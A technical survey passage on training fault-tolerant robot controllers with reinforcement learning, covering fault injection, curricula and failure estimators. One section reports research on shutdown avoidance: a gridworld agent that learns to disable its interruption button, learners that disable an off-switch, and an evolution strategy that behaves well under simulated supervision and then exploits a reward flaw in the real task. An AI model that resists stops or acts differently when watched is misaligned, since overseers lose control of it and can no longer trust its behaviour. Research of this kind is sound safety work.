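An activation cost is the smallest loss, in units of reward, that the designer wants to protect against. Mguni and colleagues acknowledge that the right value is not obvious in some applications. It depends on the scale of the rewards and on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a limp reduces the walking robot's total discounted reward by 30, so an activation cost of 50 rules out the attack, but with γ = 0.999 the same limp reduces it by 300 and the adversary attacks at once. If the attacker is a person, the monetary cost of an attack could guide the choice, but the designer would still have to convert that amount into reward.

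It is probably safer to train several controllers with different objectives, test each with and without failures, and choose one by comparing both scores. The operator can then see how much each gain in protection reduces nominal performance.

A failure budget is easier to connect to reliability data. If failures are independent and occur on 5% of trips, the chance of more than one failure in ten trips is 8.6%, and the chance of more than two is 1.2%, so a budget of two covers almost 99% of ten-trip periods. If failures have shared causes, the budget would need to be larger.

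### When the operator presses stop

An emergency stop also takes control away abruptly, but the operator wants the machine to accept it. The controller–stopper game does not represent who stopped the machine, only the post-failure value G(s). If the reward after a shutdown is zero, a controller with positive expected reward from continuing has the same incentive to avoid the operator's stop as to avoid an attack.

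*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this. An agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step, for at most 100 steps. It has to pass through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the end. It can disable the interruption by first stepping on a button. An interrupted run earns about −100, so the agent earns much more on average by taking the few extra steps to the button, although the designer wants it to leave the button alone.

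One remedy is to set the payoff G(s) equal to the value of continuing, so that the controller gains nothing by avoiding the stop. Stuart Armstrong proposed this compensation in 2015. It has to be exact in every state, because a controller that receives too little will avoid stops and one that receives too much will seek them.

Penalising disobedience has a different weakness, because a valuable enough task can outweigh any finite penalty. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any task reward, so the designer would have to give the stop command strict priority over every other goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward function can meet all five standard conditions for accepting human correction across a broad class of environments. In those environments the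 agent can rewrite its own reward, which a motor controller normally can't do.

### Learning as if the stop would never come

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong change what the agent learns from an interruption without changing its rewards. In their example, a warehouse robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back inside. This lowers the average reward for an outdoor trip to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although nobody meant to change its task.

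Their solution treats the interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the environment. The machine follows

(1 − θI(s)) π(a|s) + θI(s) π_stop(a|s)

Here π is the learned policy and π_stop is the policy that takes over during an interruption, for example by keeping the machine still. I(s) is 1 if the operator has called for a stop and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the machine then obeys.

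This is the mixture from the probabilistic action-robust MDP, with θI(s) in place of α. Tessler and colleagues want the controller to plan for the override, whereas Orseau and Armstrong want it to learn as if no override would ever happen again. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its policy approaches the one that would be best with no further interruptions.

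They show with two states and a discount factor of 0.5 that maximising the actual return can violate this. Action a earns 1 in either state and takes the machine from the first state to the second, where an interruption can force it to take b for a reward of 0. In the first state, b earns 0.9 and keeps the machine there. Without interruptions, always choosing a from the first state is worth 2 and always choosing b is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, choosing a is worth at most 1.75, so the machine chooses b and stays in the first state, where it cannot be interrupted.

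Whether a learner falls into this trap depends on which next action's value it uses in its update. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, while Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the value of the next action the machine takes. When an interruption forces b in the second state, Sarsa lowers its estimate for going there, while Q-learning still uses the value of a. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. A modified version, Safe Sarsa, is safely interruptible because it draws the next action in its update from the learner's own policy, even if the machine executes a different one.

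The proofs require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, which it can't do if every stop succeeds. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ, the probability that a stop succeeds, rise towards 1 during learning. Under one of their schedules, the stop button could have a 10% chance of failing on the hundredth visit to a state and a 1% chance on the ten-thousandth. These failure rates are acceptable in a simulator but hardly acceptable for an emergency stop on a real machine.

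### A rule that ignores stops also ignores damage

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested four learning rules in a version of the off-switch grid. Q-learning left the switch alone. So did Virtual Sarsa, which makes the same change as Safe Sarsa, although its individual runs fluctuated. Ordinary Sarsa disabled the switch, as did an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps changes that raise the total reward.

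Leike and colleagues had suggested that an algorithm's response to interruptions depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does and Q-learning doesn't. But Virtual Sarsa also learns about its own policy and still ignores interruptions, so Langlois and Everitt attribute the difference to the equation each algorithm is designed to satisfy.

In another of their tests, a supervisor first ran the agent's policy in a simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited a flaw in the reward during the simulation. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both, so the supervisor caught it every time and it earned less than the evolution strategy.

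The results were reversed in a test of self-damage. The agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky on its way to a goal, but many of its actions then became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it. A learning rule that doesn't account for the operator's override also doesn't account for the loss of the agent's own actuators, so a fault-tolerant controller can't use Q-learning for everything.

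Langlois and Everitt propose a solution that works if the designer can choose how to record each event. When an operator stops the machine, the program records the action the machine executed. If the controller commanded "forward" and the machine stood still, Q-learning updates its value for standing still and leaves "forward" unchanged. When a fault occurs, the program records the command instead. The value of "forward" then falls because the command no longer moves the machine, and the controller learns to avoid the damage.

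This requires the program to know which event occurred. Orseau and Armstrong mention a digitally signed stop message. Signing would help because an attacker who could forge the message could also keep the controller from learning about the attack. The capped Q-learning rule for the controller–stopper game needs the same care, because the cap teaches the controller to avoid whatever event G describes. If G includes operator stops, Q-learning is no longer indifferent to them.

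Many robot controllers don't use Q-learning. Leike and colleagues class both Sarsa and policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to raise its return, as unsafe without modification. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes moving an interrupted agent into a simulation where it keeps earning reward, so it never experiences a loss. In *Parenting* (2019), an agent learned from a person's preferences between short clips of behaviour in a similar grid. After 50 queries, its policy avoided the disabling button in all 100 trials.

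Good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an argument by Krakovna and Kramár that many reward functions fit the same training data, and that one can construct new situations in which most of them favour avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these functions.

Ignoring stops during training can also make them physically harmful, because a quadruped that learns as if nobody will ever stop it isn't rewarded for choosing postures in which a sudden stop is harmless. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the related case in which the operator announces a stop in advance and wants the machine to prepare for it without resisting. For unannounced stops, a designer could put the stop circuit where the controller can't affect it and train with stops at random moments, unrelated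 to what the robot is doing. If G(s) is lower in postures from which the robot would fall if stopped, the controller then learns to avoid those postures, but it can't learn to make the stops less frequent.

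## Choosing which failures to train on

A controller needs to practise on failures during training, whatever its objective. A twelve-motor robot has thousands of failure modes, even without counting motors that weaken or lock, and each can begin at any moment. Training can only cover a sample of these, so the designer has to decide how to pick it.

### The fault-injection loop

Fault injection adds a few steps to an ordinary training loop. Gravina and colleagues trained Kyon as follows:

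1. At the start of each 20-second episode, the program picks one of the twelve joints and a moment for it to fail, both at random. The failure is always a loss of torque. A program that covered several types of failure would pick the type here as well.
2. The program looks up the current severity for that joint, which is the fraction k of its torque that will remain.
3. The robot walks normally until the chosen moment. From then on, the simulator multiplies the joint's torque by k at every step.
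4. The episode continues until the time runs out or the robot's body hits the ground, and the controller keeps earning rewards on the damaged robot.
5. The training algorithm updates the network with the latest 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, from each of the 8,192 simulated robots. Then the loop repeats.

The algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes successful actions more likely but limits how far each update can change the policy.

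The reward may have to change when the joint fails. Kyon normally earns a small reward for placing its feet in a regular rhythm. After the failure, the program leaves the damaged leg out of this reward, because otherwise the robot would lose reward for a limp it can't avoid.

The multiplier's effect also depends on where the program applies it. On Kyon it acts on the torque, so a multiplier of zero leaves the joint limp. On two simulated walking robots, the four-legged Go2 and the two-legged Cassie, Zhang and colleagues instead multiply the difference between each joint's target angle and a default angle. With a multiplier of zero, the feedback loop that sets the torque still works and holds the joint at its default angle. Their "fully disabled" joint therefore behaves more like a locked joint than an unpowered one.

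### Why a failure should come in mid-episode

A simpler program would break the joint before the episode begins, so the robot starts in a normal standing pose with one limp knee and learns to walk from there. It gets little practice at handling the failure as it happens, when the robot may be moving at 1.5 m/s with its weight on the knee that gives way.

Starting episodes with a part already broken trains the controller to achieve a good G(s), the post-failure value in the random-failure equation, only from the states that a limping robot visits. Breaking parts mid-episode also trains it from the states where an intact robot is likely to be when something breaks. Training then also favors avoiding postures with a low G(s) while the robot is intact, because a failure there reduces the reward.

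However, failures are far more common in training than on a real robot. If the failure is equally likely at any moment in 20 seconds, Kyon has one failure for every 10 seconds of intact walking. If each motor failed once in 10,000 hours, a real robot with twelve motors would have one failure about every 830 hours, which is 300,000 times less often. Training needs the exaggerated rate to produce enough data on failures, but it may make the controller more cautious than the real rate justifies. Kyon's low discount factor limits this effect, because the controller gives little weight to failures more than a second or two away.

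Gravina and colleagues don't compare their controller with one trained on joints that are broken from the start, so the size of the benefit is unknown, and it may be small for some faults. Zhang and colleagues normally keep the damage fixed for a whole episode, yet in one demonstration their Go2 kept walking after five joints weakened 1.5 seconds into the run.

### Sampling failures at random

The simplest way to choose failures is to give each one the same probability. Kim, Shin and Kim (2024), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion with Impaired Joints Using Random Joint Masking*, used 13 scenarios, one with every joint working and twelve that each impair a different joint. The program sets an impaired joint's torque and commanded action to zero. Many simulated robots run different scenarios at once, and a single network learns from all of them. The resulting controller enabled a real Go1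 quadruped to walk with impaired joints, indoors and outdoors. A curriculum, or planned order of training tasks, determines which scenarios are in use at each stage, so the method isn't purely uniform.

An early test of purely uniform sampling went badly. Okamoto, Kera and Kawamoto (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control*, trained Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. At the start of each episode, the program simulated a failure by multiplying a random leg's motor output by a number k. The uniform method drew k from between 0 (dead) and 1.5 (stronger than normal). The baseline was a policy trained only on the intact robot.

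Okamoto and colleagues trained each method five times and ran 100 trials per trained policy, both with an intact robot and with k between 0 and 0.5 in one leg. Although the uniformly trained policy had practiced with failures, it earned less reward and walked less far than the baseline in both tests.

Newer results are more favourable to training on random damage. Zhang and colleagues compared it with training on intact joints in eleven simulated tasks, and it gave better results in ten. In the eight walking and running tasks, the gains ranged from 1% to 47%. The exception was a robot arm stacking cubes, whose success rate fell from 12.2% to 11.1%, a difference that could easily be noise with three training runs. But in all eleven tasks, a policy that also received an estimate of each joint's condition did better still. For the two-legged robot Cassie on flat ground, random damage alone raised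 the return from 14.9 to 16.9, and adding the estimates raised it to 52.1.

One plausible reason is that a policy that can't detect which joint is damaged has to use a compromise between several gaits. Uniform sampling also provides few examples of the most severe damage. In Okamoto's setup, only one episode in fifteen had k below 0.1.

### From hard to easy, or from easy to hard

A curriculum usually starts with easy tasks and makes them harder as the learner improves. Okamoto and colleagues compared this order with its reverse. Their algorithm, adaptive curriculum dynamics randomisation (ACDR), draws k from a range. In the hard-to-easy version, both limits of the range start at 0, which disables the leg completely. Whenever the robot's average return over a set number of episodes reaches a threshold, the program raises both limits by 0.01 and raises the threshold to that average. In the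 easy-to-hard version, both limits start at 1.5 and go down.

The hard-to-easy version had the highest reward and the longest walking distance of all the methods, whether the robot was intact or damaged. It also had the highest reward at every severity tested between k = 0 and k = 1. Hard-to-easy still beat easy-to-hard when the severity changed on a fixed schedule instead of adapting to the robot's progress. Robots trained on the fixed hard-to-easy schedule earned more reward than the baseline but walked less far, because the reward includes a point per step for not falling, which a robot can earn without walking much.

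To find out why the order mattered, Okamoto and colleagues trained policies with k fixed at a single value. Training with k = 1.4 gave the best average reward over the range from 0 to 1, while training with a dead or nearly dead leg gave low rewards. They concluded that easy-to-hard training harms the policy because it ends with a dead leg. They tested this by repeating the experiment with k between 0.5 and 1.5. The easy-to-hard policies improved, which fits this explanation. The hard-to-easy and uniform policies also improved, which suggests that no method needed practice with a dead leg.

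Forgetting is probably part of the explanation. In the rule as printed in the paper, both limits of the severity range start at the same value and move by the same amount, so every episode at a given stage has the same severity. By the end of easy-to-hard training, the robot has recently practised only with a badly damaged leg. Its test reward fell as the leg became healthier, as one would expect if it had forgotten how to walk with four good legs.

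The adaptive rule also gives an advantage to the hard-to-easy order. Its threshold only rises, and a rising threshold is easier to meet when the leg is getting stronger than when it is getting weaker. This can't fully explain why the hard-to-easy order did better, because the fixed schedules have no threshold and gave the same ranking.

Later work has mostly kept the usual order, from mild failures to severe ones. Gravina and colleagues describe such curricula as common and used partly to avoid forgetting. In their own curriculum, a failing joint starts with 25% of its torque. After each episode in which the robot follows its speed commands well and doesn't fall, the joint's torque drops by 1.25 percentage points, so it reaches zero after 20 successful episodes.

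Their controller still walks well when intact, probably because each episode begins with an intact robot. If Kyon doesn't fall, about half of its experience comes from before the failure, however severe the failures have become. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) similarly advises designers to keep training on earlier cases as they add harder ones. Gravina and colleagues didn't try the reverse order, so their result doesn't refute Okamoto's. It shows that training can end with dead joints without ruining the policy. A designer using either order should check that the easy cases stay in training throughout.

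### Training on the worst failures

The program can search for the failures that the current policy handles worst instead of following a schedule. In *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) train a policy on one set of broken joints for a fixed number of episodes, search for a set that harms the updated policy more, and train on that set. They expect what the policy learns from hard cases to carry over to easier ones.

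Their search is greedy. It tests the policy with each joint broken in turn and selects the joint whose failure reduces performance most. With that joint still broken, it tests each possible second joint, and continues until a chosen number of joints are broken. For a hand with nine joints, finding a bad pair this way takes 17 tests instead of the 36 needed to try every pair. With twelve joints and four failures, it takes 42 instead of 495.

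A greedy search can miss the worst combination of failures. Suppose a hand succeeds 70% of the time without joint A, and 95% of the time without only B or only C, because B and C can replace each other. If both B and C fail, the hand never succeeds. The search picks A first, so it never tests B and C together. Yang and colleagues accept this risk because training only needs a case that is hard enough.

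They used a search instead of a neural-network adversary because choosing which joints to break is a single decision. A learned adversary makes more sense when failures happen in sequence, as they can in a team of agents or a power grid.

The learning algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied and reuses old experience stored in a replay buffer. The buffer may help prevent forgetting, because it still contains data from earlier sets of broken joints after the search has moved on to new ones. PPO, by contrast, discards its data after each update.

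Yang and colleagues used adversarial training to teach a three-fingered hand to turn a valve by 180 degrees with broken joints. Each broken joint was stuck at a random angle, and its angle sensor always read zero. The baseline was ordinary SAC trained without damage. They ran ten trials for each pair of broken joints, in simulation and on the real hand. The adversarially trained policy coped with most pairs and had similar success rates in both settings, while the baseline mostly failed. They also trained a quadruped to walk to a target with one or two broken joints. It succeeded more often than the baseline, but was tested only in simulation.

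The results don't show how much the adversary contributed, because the new policy also trained on damage and received a list of broken joints as input, while the baseline did neither. A fairer comparison would be with a policy that receives the same list but trains on randomly chosen failures. In the single-joint experiments, the baseline couldn't turn the real valve even with every joint working, so part of the gap on hardware comes from the new policy's better transfer from the simulator.

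In 2020, training produced a successful policy only when the policy was given a list of the broken joints. Kyon's controller shows that this list is no longer required, since it infers what it needs from its sensors. But Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, found that specialised policies selected by a known fault beat single policies of similar size.

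A search can also expose weaknesses in a trained controller. In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) used one to find joint disturbances that made a simulated walker fall.

### Failures that are not on the list

All three ways of choosing failures start from a list that the designer wrote. Zhong and colleagues observe that studies of fault-tolerant walking have covered more joints, severities and types of failure over time, but still define them in advance. A policy trained this way may learn to handle only the listed failures, without gaining a general ability to cope with damage. Whether it can handle a new failure depends on how that failure differs from the listed ones.

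Policies can cope with some failures more severe than those in training. In Okamoto's second experiment, the Ant robot trained with at least half of each leg's power and could still walk when one leg hardly worked. Ant is an easy test, however. Yang and colleagues criticise earlier damage studies for using low robots with widely spread legs, which rarely fall over, and Ant has that shape. A taller robot may need a completely different gait. Kyon often switches to three legs when a knee loses power, and a policy trained only with slightly weak knees would not have needed to learn that.

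There is also good evidence that policies can handle new combinations of familiar faults. Zhang and colleagues tested Go2 and Cassie with up to eight of twelve joints damaged, each at one of four severities. Eight damaged joints alone allow about 32 million conditions, so the policy can have trained on only a small share of them. With six to eight damaged joints, Cassie's average return was 40.5, compared with 3.9 for a policy trained on intact joints. Over all conditions, the policy trained on damage beat the one trained on intact joints 94% of the time on Go2 and 84% on Cassie.

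It is much less clear whether training on one type of failure prepares a robot for another. A robot needs different gaits for unpowered and locked joints, so a policy trained on one type may use the wrong gait for the other. Zhang and colleagues leave locked joints, delayed responses, damage that changes over time, and combined sensor and motor faults to future work.

Yang and colleagues tested one disturbance that wasn't on their list by adding random noise to the real hand's commands. Their policy succeeded in 23 of 30 trials, compared with 3 of 30 for the baseline. This suggests some general robustness, but the difference is hard to interpret because the baseline had trouble with the real valve.

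Tests on real robots check whether the simulator was accurate, not whether the list of training failures was complete. *Saving the Limping* reports that a controller trained on simulated joint locking worked on a physical quadruped without further training. On Kyon, the software created the fault exactly as in training, and the motor itself was sound. A burned-out motor may also drag on the joint, and a broken gear may catch at some angles. In simulation, Kyon also handled failures on terrain that was new to it, including stairs of a new shape and 13-degree ramps, but the fault was the same as in training.

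### Learning again after the failure

A robot can also keep learning after it meets a failure it wasn't trained on. Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compared how well PPO and SAC do this. Each algorithm learned its task on an intact simulated robot, then had to adapt to a new fault. The Ant robot had one of four faults in a single leg: a restricted range of motion in the hip, the same restriction in the ankle, a lower leg broken off halfway, or a lower leg broken halfway with the loose end still attached. A robot arm had either a shoulder sensor stuck at one reading or an elbow that moved slightly too far. Schoepp and colleagues ran every experiment 30 times.

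They also varied how much each algorithm kept from before the fault. The best choice on Ant differed between the two:

| Ant, range over four faults | Return right after the fault | Return after 300,000 more steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, keeping its network | 934 to 2,919 | 3,006 to 4,681 |
| SAC, starting from scratch | – | 1,506 to 2,273 |

PPO did better early on when it kept its old network. Keeping it hurt only with the stuck shoulder sensor, where the arm worked normally but the network received a false reading. On Ant, SAC generally did better early on if it discarded both its network and its replay buffer, possibly because its old policy favoured actions that no longer suited the damaged leg. If it kept the network, it usually did better to keep the buffer too, since a sudden change to unfamiliar data can make learning unstable.

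PPO clearly outperformed SAC on Ant, and the two were about equal on the arm, where SAC needed only half as many steps. The Ant result may be partly due to the settings. Schoepp and colleagues tuned both algorithms on the intact robot, which gave a discount factor of 0.98 for PPO and 0.81 for SAC. The effective horizon was therefore about 62 steps for PPO but only 5 for SAC, which is very short for a walking robot.

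The minutes of adaptation that Schoepp and colleagues describe are the computer's running time. PPO took 30 minutes for 3 million steps, or about 1,700 steps per second. At Kyon's 50 steps per second, the same amount of practice would take almost 17 hours, and even the first 300,000 steps would take 100 minutes. A physical robot would spend that time trying actions with a damaged leg, and it could fall or break something else before it learned to walk again.

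## Detecting a failure and adapting to it

A robot that relearns to walk after a failure may need hours of practice. To shorten this, Cully and colleagues (2015), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used simulation to build a repertoire of gaits before anything broke. The damaged robot then tried some of them and kept one that still worked. Zhang and colleagues credit this work with showing that robots can recover from damage by finding compensating behaviours. But each trial takes seconds of walking, which is too slow when a knee gives way in mid-stride.

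In *Learning to adapt in dynamic, real-world environments through meta-reinforcement learning*, Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2019) train a network to predict a robot's motion. The training prepares the network to adapt to new conditions, such as a crippled leg, through a small correction to its weights that uses only the most recent moments of data.

Most newer controllers keep their weights fixed after training. Their training in simulation already covers many failures, so on the robot they only have to identify which one has happened.

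### A failure that no sensor reports

Few robots have a sensor that detects which parts have failed. At the same joint angles and body tilt, a robot with a working knee may need to push harder with it, while a robot with a failed knee needs to shift its weight to its other legs. A policy that receives only the current angles and tilt has to respond to both cases in the same way.

*Adaptive Compensation for Robotic Joint Failures Using Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Pham, Aikins and colleagues, 2024) treats a robot arm with a faulty joint as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the controller receives observations instead of the full state. To act optimally, the controller needs a belief, which is a probability for every possible state based on all past observations and commands. In simulation, a seven-joint arm learned to open a drawer while a joint was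 dead or worked only intermittently, and succeeded 93.6% of the time on average.

If the mode is the only thing the sensors miss, Bayes' rule gives the belief b. When command a changes the readings from o to o′, the new probability of mode m is

b′(m) ∝ p(o′|o,a,m) Σₙ P(m|n) b(n)

P(m|n) is the probability that mode n turns into mode m in one step, so it contains the hazard rate. The factor p(o′|o,a,m) measures how well the new readings fit mode m. The sign ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

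For example, suppose a command turns a working knee by 0.1 radians in one step and a dead knee not at all, and the sensor has random errors of about 0.05 radians. After a failure, each step's reading typically multiplies the odds that the knee is dead by about 7. If the motor fails once in 10,000 hours and receives 50 commands a second, the chance of a failure at any particular step is about one in 1.8 billion. At that starting probability, a dead knee becomes as likely as a working one after about 11 steps, or 0.2 seconds.

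### The gap between command and motion

p(o′|o,a,m) is hard to write down for a robot on rough ground, so designers train a network to infer the fault from recent sensor readings and commands. On Kyon, the inputs include the difference between each joint's target and measured angles.

A single measurement of the gap between a joint's position and its target can't show whether the joint has failed, because Kyon's joints need a gap to produce torque. Gravina and colleagues' feedback loop produces 300 newton-metres per radian of gap, so a working knee that holds up a load of 30 newton-metres sits 0.1 radians from its target. A failed knee can show the same gap at one moment, but it then keeps folding, whereas a working knee pushes back.

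The experiments on Kyon's memory fit this explanation. Performance improved most when the input grew from one set of readings to two, while three, five or seven sets added little more. However, part of the improvement may come from knowing the joint velocities, which Kyon's policy doesn't receive but can work out from two successive readings.

Some failures produce no gap between expected and measured readings at first. If a motor fails while its joint hangs still, the readings hardly change until the joint is next told to move or has to bear a load. For a leg in the air, that could be when the foot lands.

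### The delay before recognition

In a simulated run by Zhong and colleagues, the fault estimator identified the failed joint about 0.05 seconds, or two to three control steps, after each failure. It was faster than in the knee example, possibly because failures are much more common in training. At Kyon's training rate of about one failure per joint in 6,000 steps of intact walking, the odds in the knee example would become even after four or five steps.

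An estimator that needs less evidence to report a failure also raises more false alarms. If a twelve-motor robot has one real failure in 830 hours, even one false alarm per hour means more than 800 false alarms for every real failure. A single run is too short to measure how often false alarms occur.

A delay in diagnosing a failure matters because a falling robot speeds up. An object in free fall drops 1.2 cm in 0.05 seconds and 20 cm in 0.2 seconds. A quadruped's working legs slow the fall, but if the diagnosis is late, the robot is already tilting and moving downwards when the controller responds.

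A longer memory makes the estimate less sensitive to noise but can delay it. Zhang and colleagues use the last ten steps, so for ten steps after a failure the data still include readings from the intact robot. Until the estimate changes, the robot depends on passive fault tolerance, because the policy is still acting as if every joint worked.

### Four ways to build the policy

In the table, o stands for the sensor readings, m for the true mode and m̂ for an estimate of it.

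| Design | Action | What changes after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all modes | π(o) | Only the readings |
| Policy with a diagnosis | π(o, m) | An input that describes the fault |
| Policy with an estimator | π(o, m̂) | An estimate from recent history |
| Separate experts | π_m̂(o) | The network that controls the robot |

A single policy is the simplest design, but data from different failures can push its weights in opposite directions during training. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Marquis and Farhood, 2026) calls this gradient interference and tests two ways of using a known diagnosis to reduce it. The simulated aircraft can have a stuck left aileron, right aileron or rudder. Six numbers describe the fault: a flag and a stuck position for each surface.

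The simpler method adds these six numbers to the policy's 34 other inputs. The alternative feeds them to a second network, which adjusts the policy from inside. In one version, a layer that normally computes σ(Wh + b) instead computes

σ(s ⊙ (Wh + b) + t)

Here h is the layer's input, W and b are its fixed weights, σ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies element by element. The second network sets the scales s and shifts t according to the fault. In training, faults never changed during a flight. When they did change, the adjusted policies performed better than the policy with extra inputs, and the advantage was largest for rudder failures.

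Marquis and Farhood assume that position sensors on the control surfaces identify the failure. Gravina and colleagues think it is rarely realistic to assume such knowledge for legged robots, so the policy usually has to work with an estimate.

Zhang and colleagues make the estimate explicit by training a network called HealthNet to estimate each joint's health value. The policy receives these estimates along with its sensor readings. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimates and the simulator's true values. The method covers both partial and complete loss of control, but it mostly hasn't been tried on gradual wear, because the damage is normally fixed for a whole episode.

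Kyon's estimate is implicit. During training, the critic receives information that the real robot lacks, including which joint has failed, and compresses its input into 32 numbers. The policy computes its own 32 numbers from the last three sets of readings, and training penalises the squared difference between the two lists. None of these numbers has to represent a particular joint. They also describe contacts, speeds and torques, which the policy needs.

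### What an estimate adds to memory

HealthNet roughly doubled Go2's return on flat ground and tripled Cassie's, compared with training on damage alone. On rough ground the gains were only 36% for Go2 and 86% for Cassie, perhaps because bumps also push joints away from their targets and make faults harder to recognise.

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the health estimate from the effect of memory, because HealthNet receives ten steps of history while the policy without it receives only the current observation. A policy with the same ten steps but no health estimate might have closed part of the gap.

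Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that reduces the estimate to a single number for the whole robot. It reached 82.3% of the full method's performance, so knowing which joint is weak seems to help. Two other versions, one without the health input and one without HealthNet, reached 74.6% and 65.4%. The policy receives the same input in both, and the paper doesn't explain the nine-point difference. With only three training runs per result, some of the smaller differences may be noise.

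Zhong and colleagues' experiments are a better test because their leg policy already receives 30 steps of history. A separate estimator uses a shorter history to predict the probability of a fault in each of the twelve leg joints. The robot's arm has its own policy, which commands the body to tilt when the arm needs to reach for something. A posture module changes that command if the tilt would put weight on a faulty leg. The table shows survival rates in simulation, averaged over six joints.

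| Controller | Joint at 10% torque | Joint at 0% torque |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-Duet, no provision for faults | 37.5% | 29.4% |
| No fault estimate for the leg policy | 67.7% | 52.5% |
| No posture module | 90.2% | 70.3% |
| Full controller | 91.8% | 80.8% |

The fault estimate raised survival by 28 percentage points when a joint was dead, even though the leg policy's history should contain the same information. The version without the estimate also had an advantage, because its posture module received the true fault. A likely explanation is that the estimator learns from correct answers, while a policy without the estimate has to discover from its rewards that a knee has failed.

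Kyon's results support this explanation. Gravina and colleagues trained each version five times and tested it on 1,024 simulated robots, each of which lost power in a random joint after five seconds. The version with both history and the penalty on the 32 numbers came closest to a policy with full access to the simulator's information, and removing either made the results worse. An explicit list of faults may therefore matter less than using the simulator's information during training, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of estimate on the same robot.

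Kyon's controller can also change its stepping frequency after it infers a fault. In one simulated test, the robot lost a front knee while walking at 0.7 m/s. A policy that couldn't control the frequency also switched to three legs, but its steps were less regular and its healthy joints accelerated harder. Gravina and colleagues had to use a different reward for that policy, so the stepping frequency may not account for the whole difference. They tested the real robot on flat ground and don't report the number of trials.

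### Separate experts

Some failures require such different movements that using one network for all of them may be a disadvantage. Turrisi and colleagues trained a Go2 for four conditions: no failure, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg and two failed hind legs. When both hind legs have failed, the robot drags its body, which has little in common with trotting.

Their controller has a shared first stage and four experts, and a fault classifier decides which expert acts. Running only one expert takes less computation than a typical mixture of experts, which adds up the outputs of several experts using learned weights. Another network estimates the robot's speed, because the usual methods assume normal foot contacts and can fail when the body drags on the ground.

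In tests on 8,192 simulated robots, the experts and a single policy did about equally well with no failure. The experts did better with one failed leg, and their advantage was largest with two. Turrisi and colleagues don't say whether the single policy also received the diagnosis. If it didn't, some of the advantage may come from knowing the fault rather than from having separate experts.

Together, the experts also have more weights than a single policy with layers of the same size. This can't be the whole explanation, because experts with 32 units per layer performed about as well as a single policy with 128. Counting only the weights between hidden layers, the four small experts have 8,192 in total and the large policy has 32,768.

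The main drawback is that each expert gets less training data, because it learns only from robots in its own condition. The 16,384 simulated robots gave each expert about 4,096. With one expert for the intact robot and one for each of twelve joints, that would fall to about 1,260. Experts are therefore most useful for a few very different conditions. In demonstrations on a real Go2, which had no baseline for comparison, the controller walked over rocks with all legs working, crossed flat ground with both hind legs disabled, and then returned to the rocks on three legs.

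### When the diagnosis is wrong

A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. If the front-left leg has failed but Zhong's estimator identifies the rear-right one instead, the posture module could move weight off a working leg and onto the failed one. Separate experts have a similar weakness, because a classifier error puts the robot under the control of a network trained for a different body.

The harm also depends on the direction of the error. Suppose normal walking is worth 1 on an undamaged robot, and a three-legged gait is worth 0.7 on an undamaged robot and 0.6 on a damaged one. A damaged robot that keeps walking normally falls, which is worth −5. The robot should then switch gaits as soon as the probability of damage passes about 5%, but a selector that picks the more probable mode switches only at 50%. In the earlier knee example, this delays the switch by only one or two steps, but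 with twice the sensor noise the delay is about six steps, or 0.12 seconds.

A policy that receives probabilities can start to compensate before the diagnosis is certain. It also needs to train with the estimator's mistakes. Zhong and colleagues give their policy the true faults for the first 3,000 of 80,000 training iterations and the estimates for the rest. Zhang's policy also trains on estimated health. Turrisi and colleagues report neither their classifier's accuracy nor any test with a wrong diagnosis, so it isn't clear how much of their advantage would remain if the diagnosis were often wrong.

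Controllers can also make errors when a failure is of a type that was not in their training. Zhong and colleagues trained only on weak and dead joints but also tested locked ones on a real robot, which had to pick up an object and place it on a table. In 60 trials for each type of fault, the robot stayed upright in 59 with a weak joint, 55 with a dead joint and 50 with a locked joint. It placed the object in 53, 47 and 39 trials, respectively.

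This suggests that an estimator can be useful without having the right category for a fault. It only indicates which joint is faulty, and moving weight off that leg may help whether the joint is limp or locked. The highest table was much harder, and the robot succeeded in only 9 of 20 trials there with a locked joint. The tests on the real robot had no baseline, so we don't know how much the estimator contributed to the successes.

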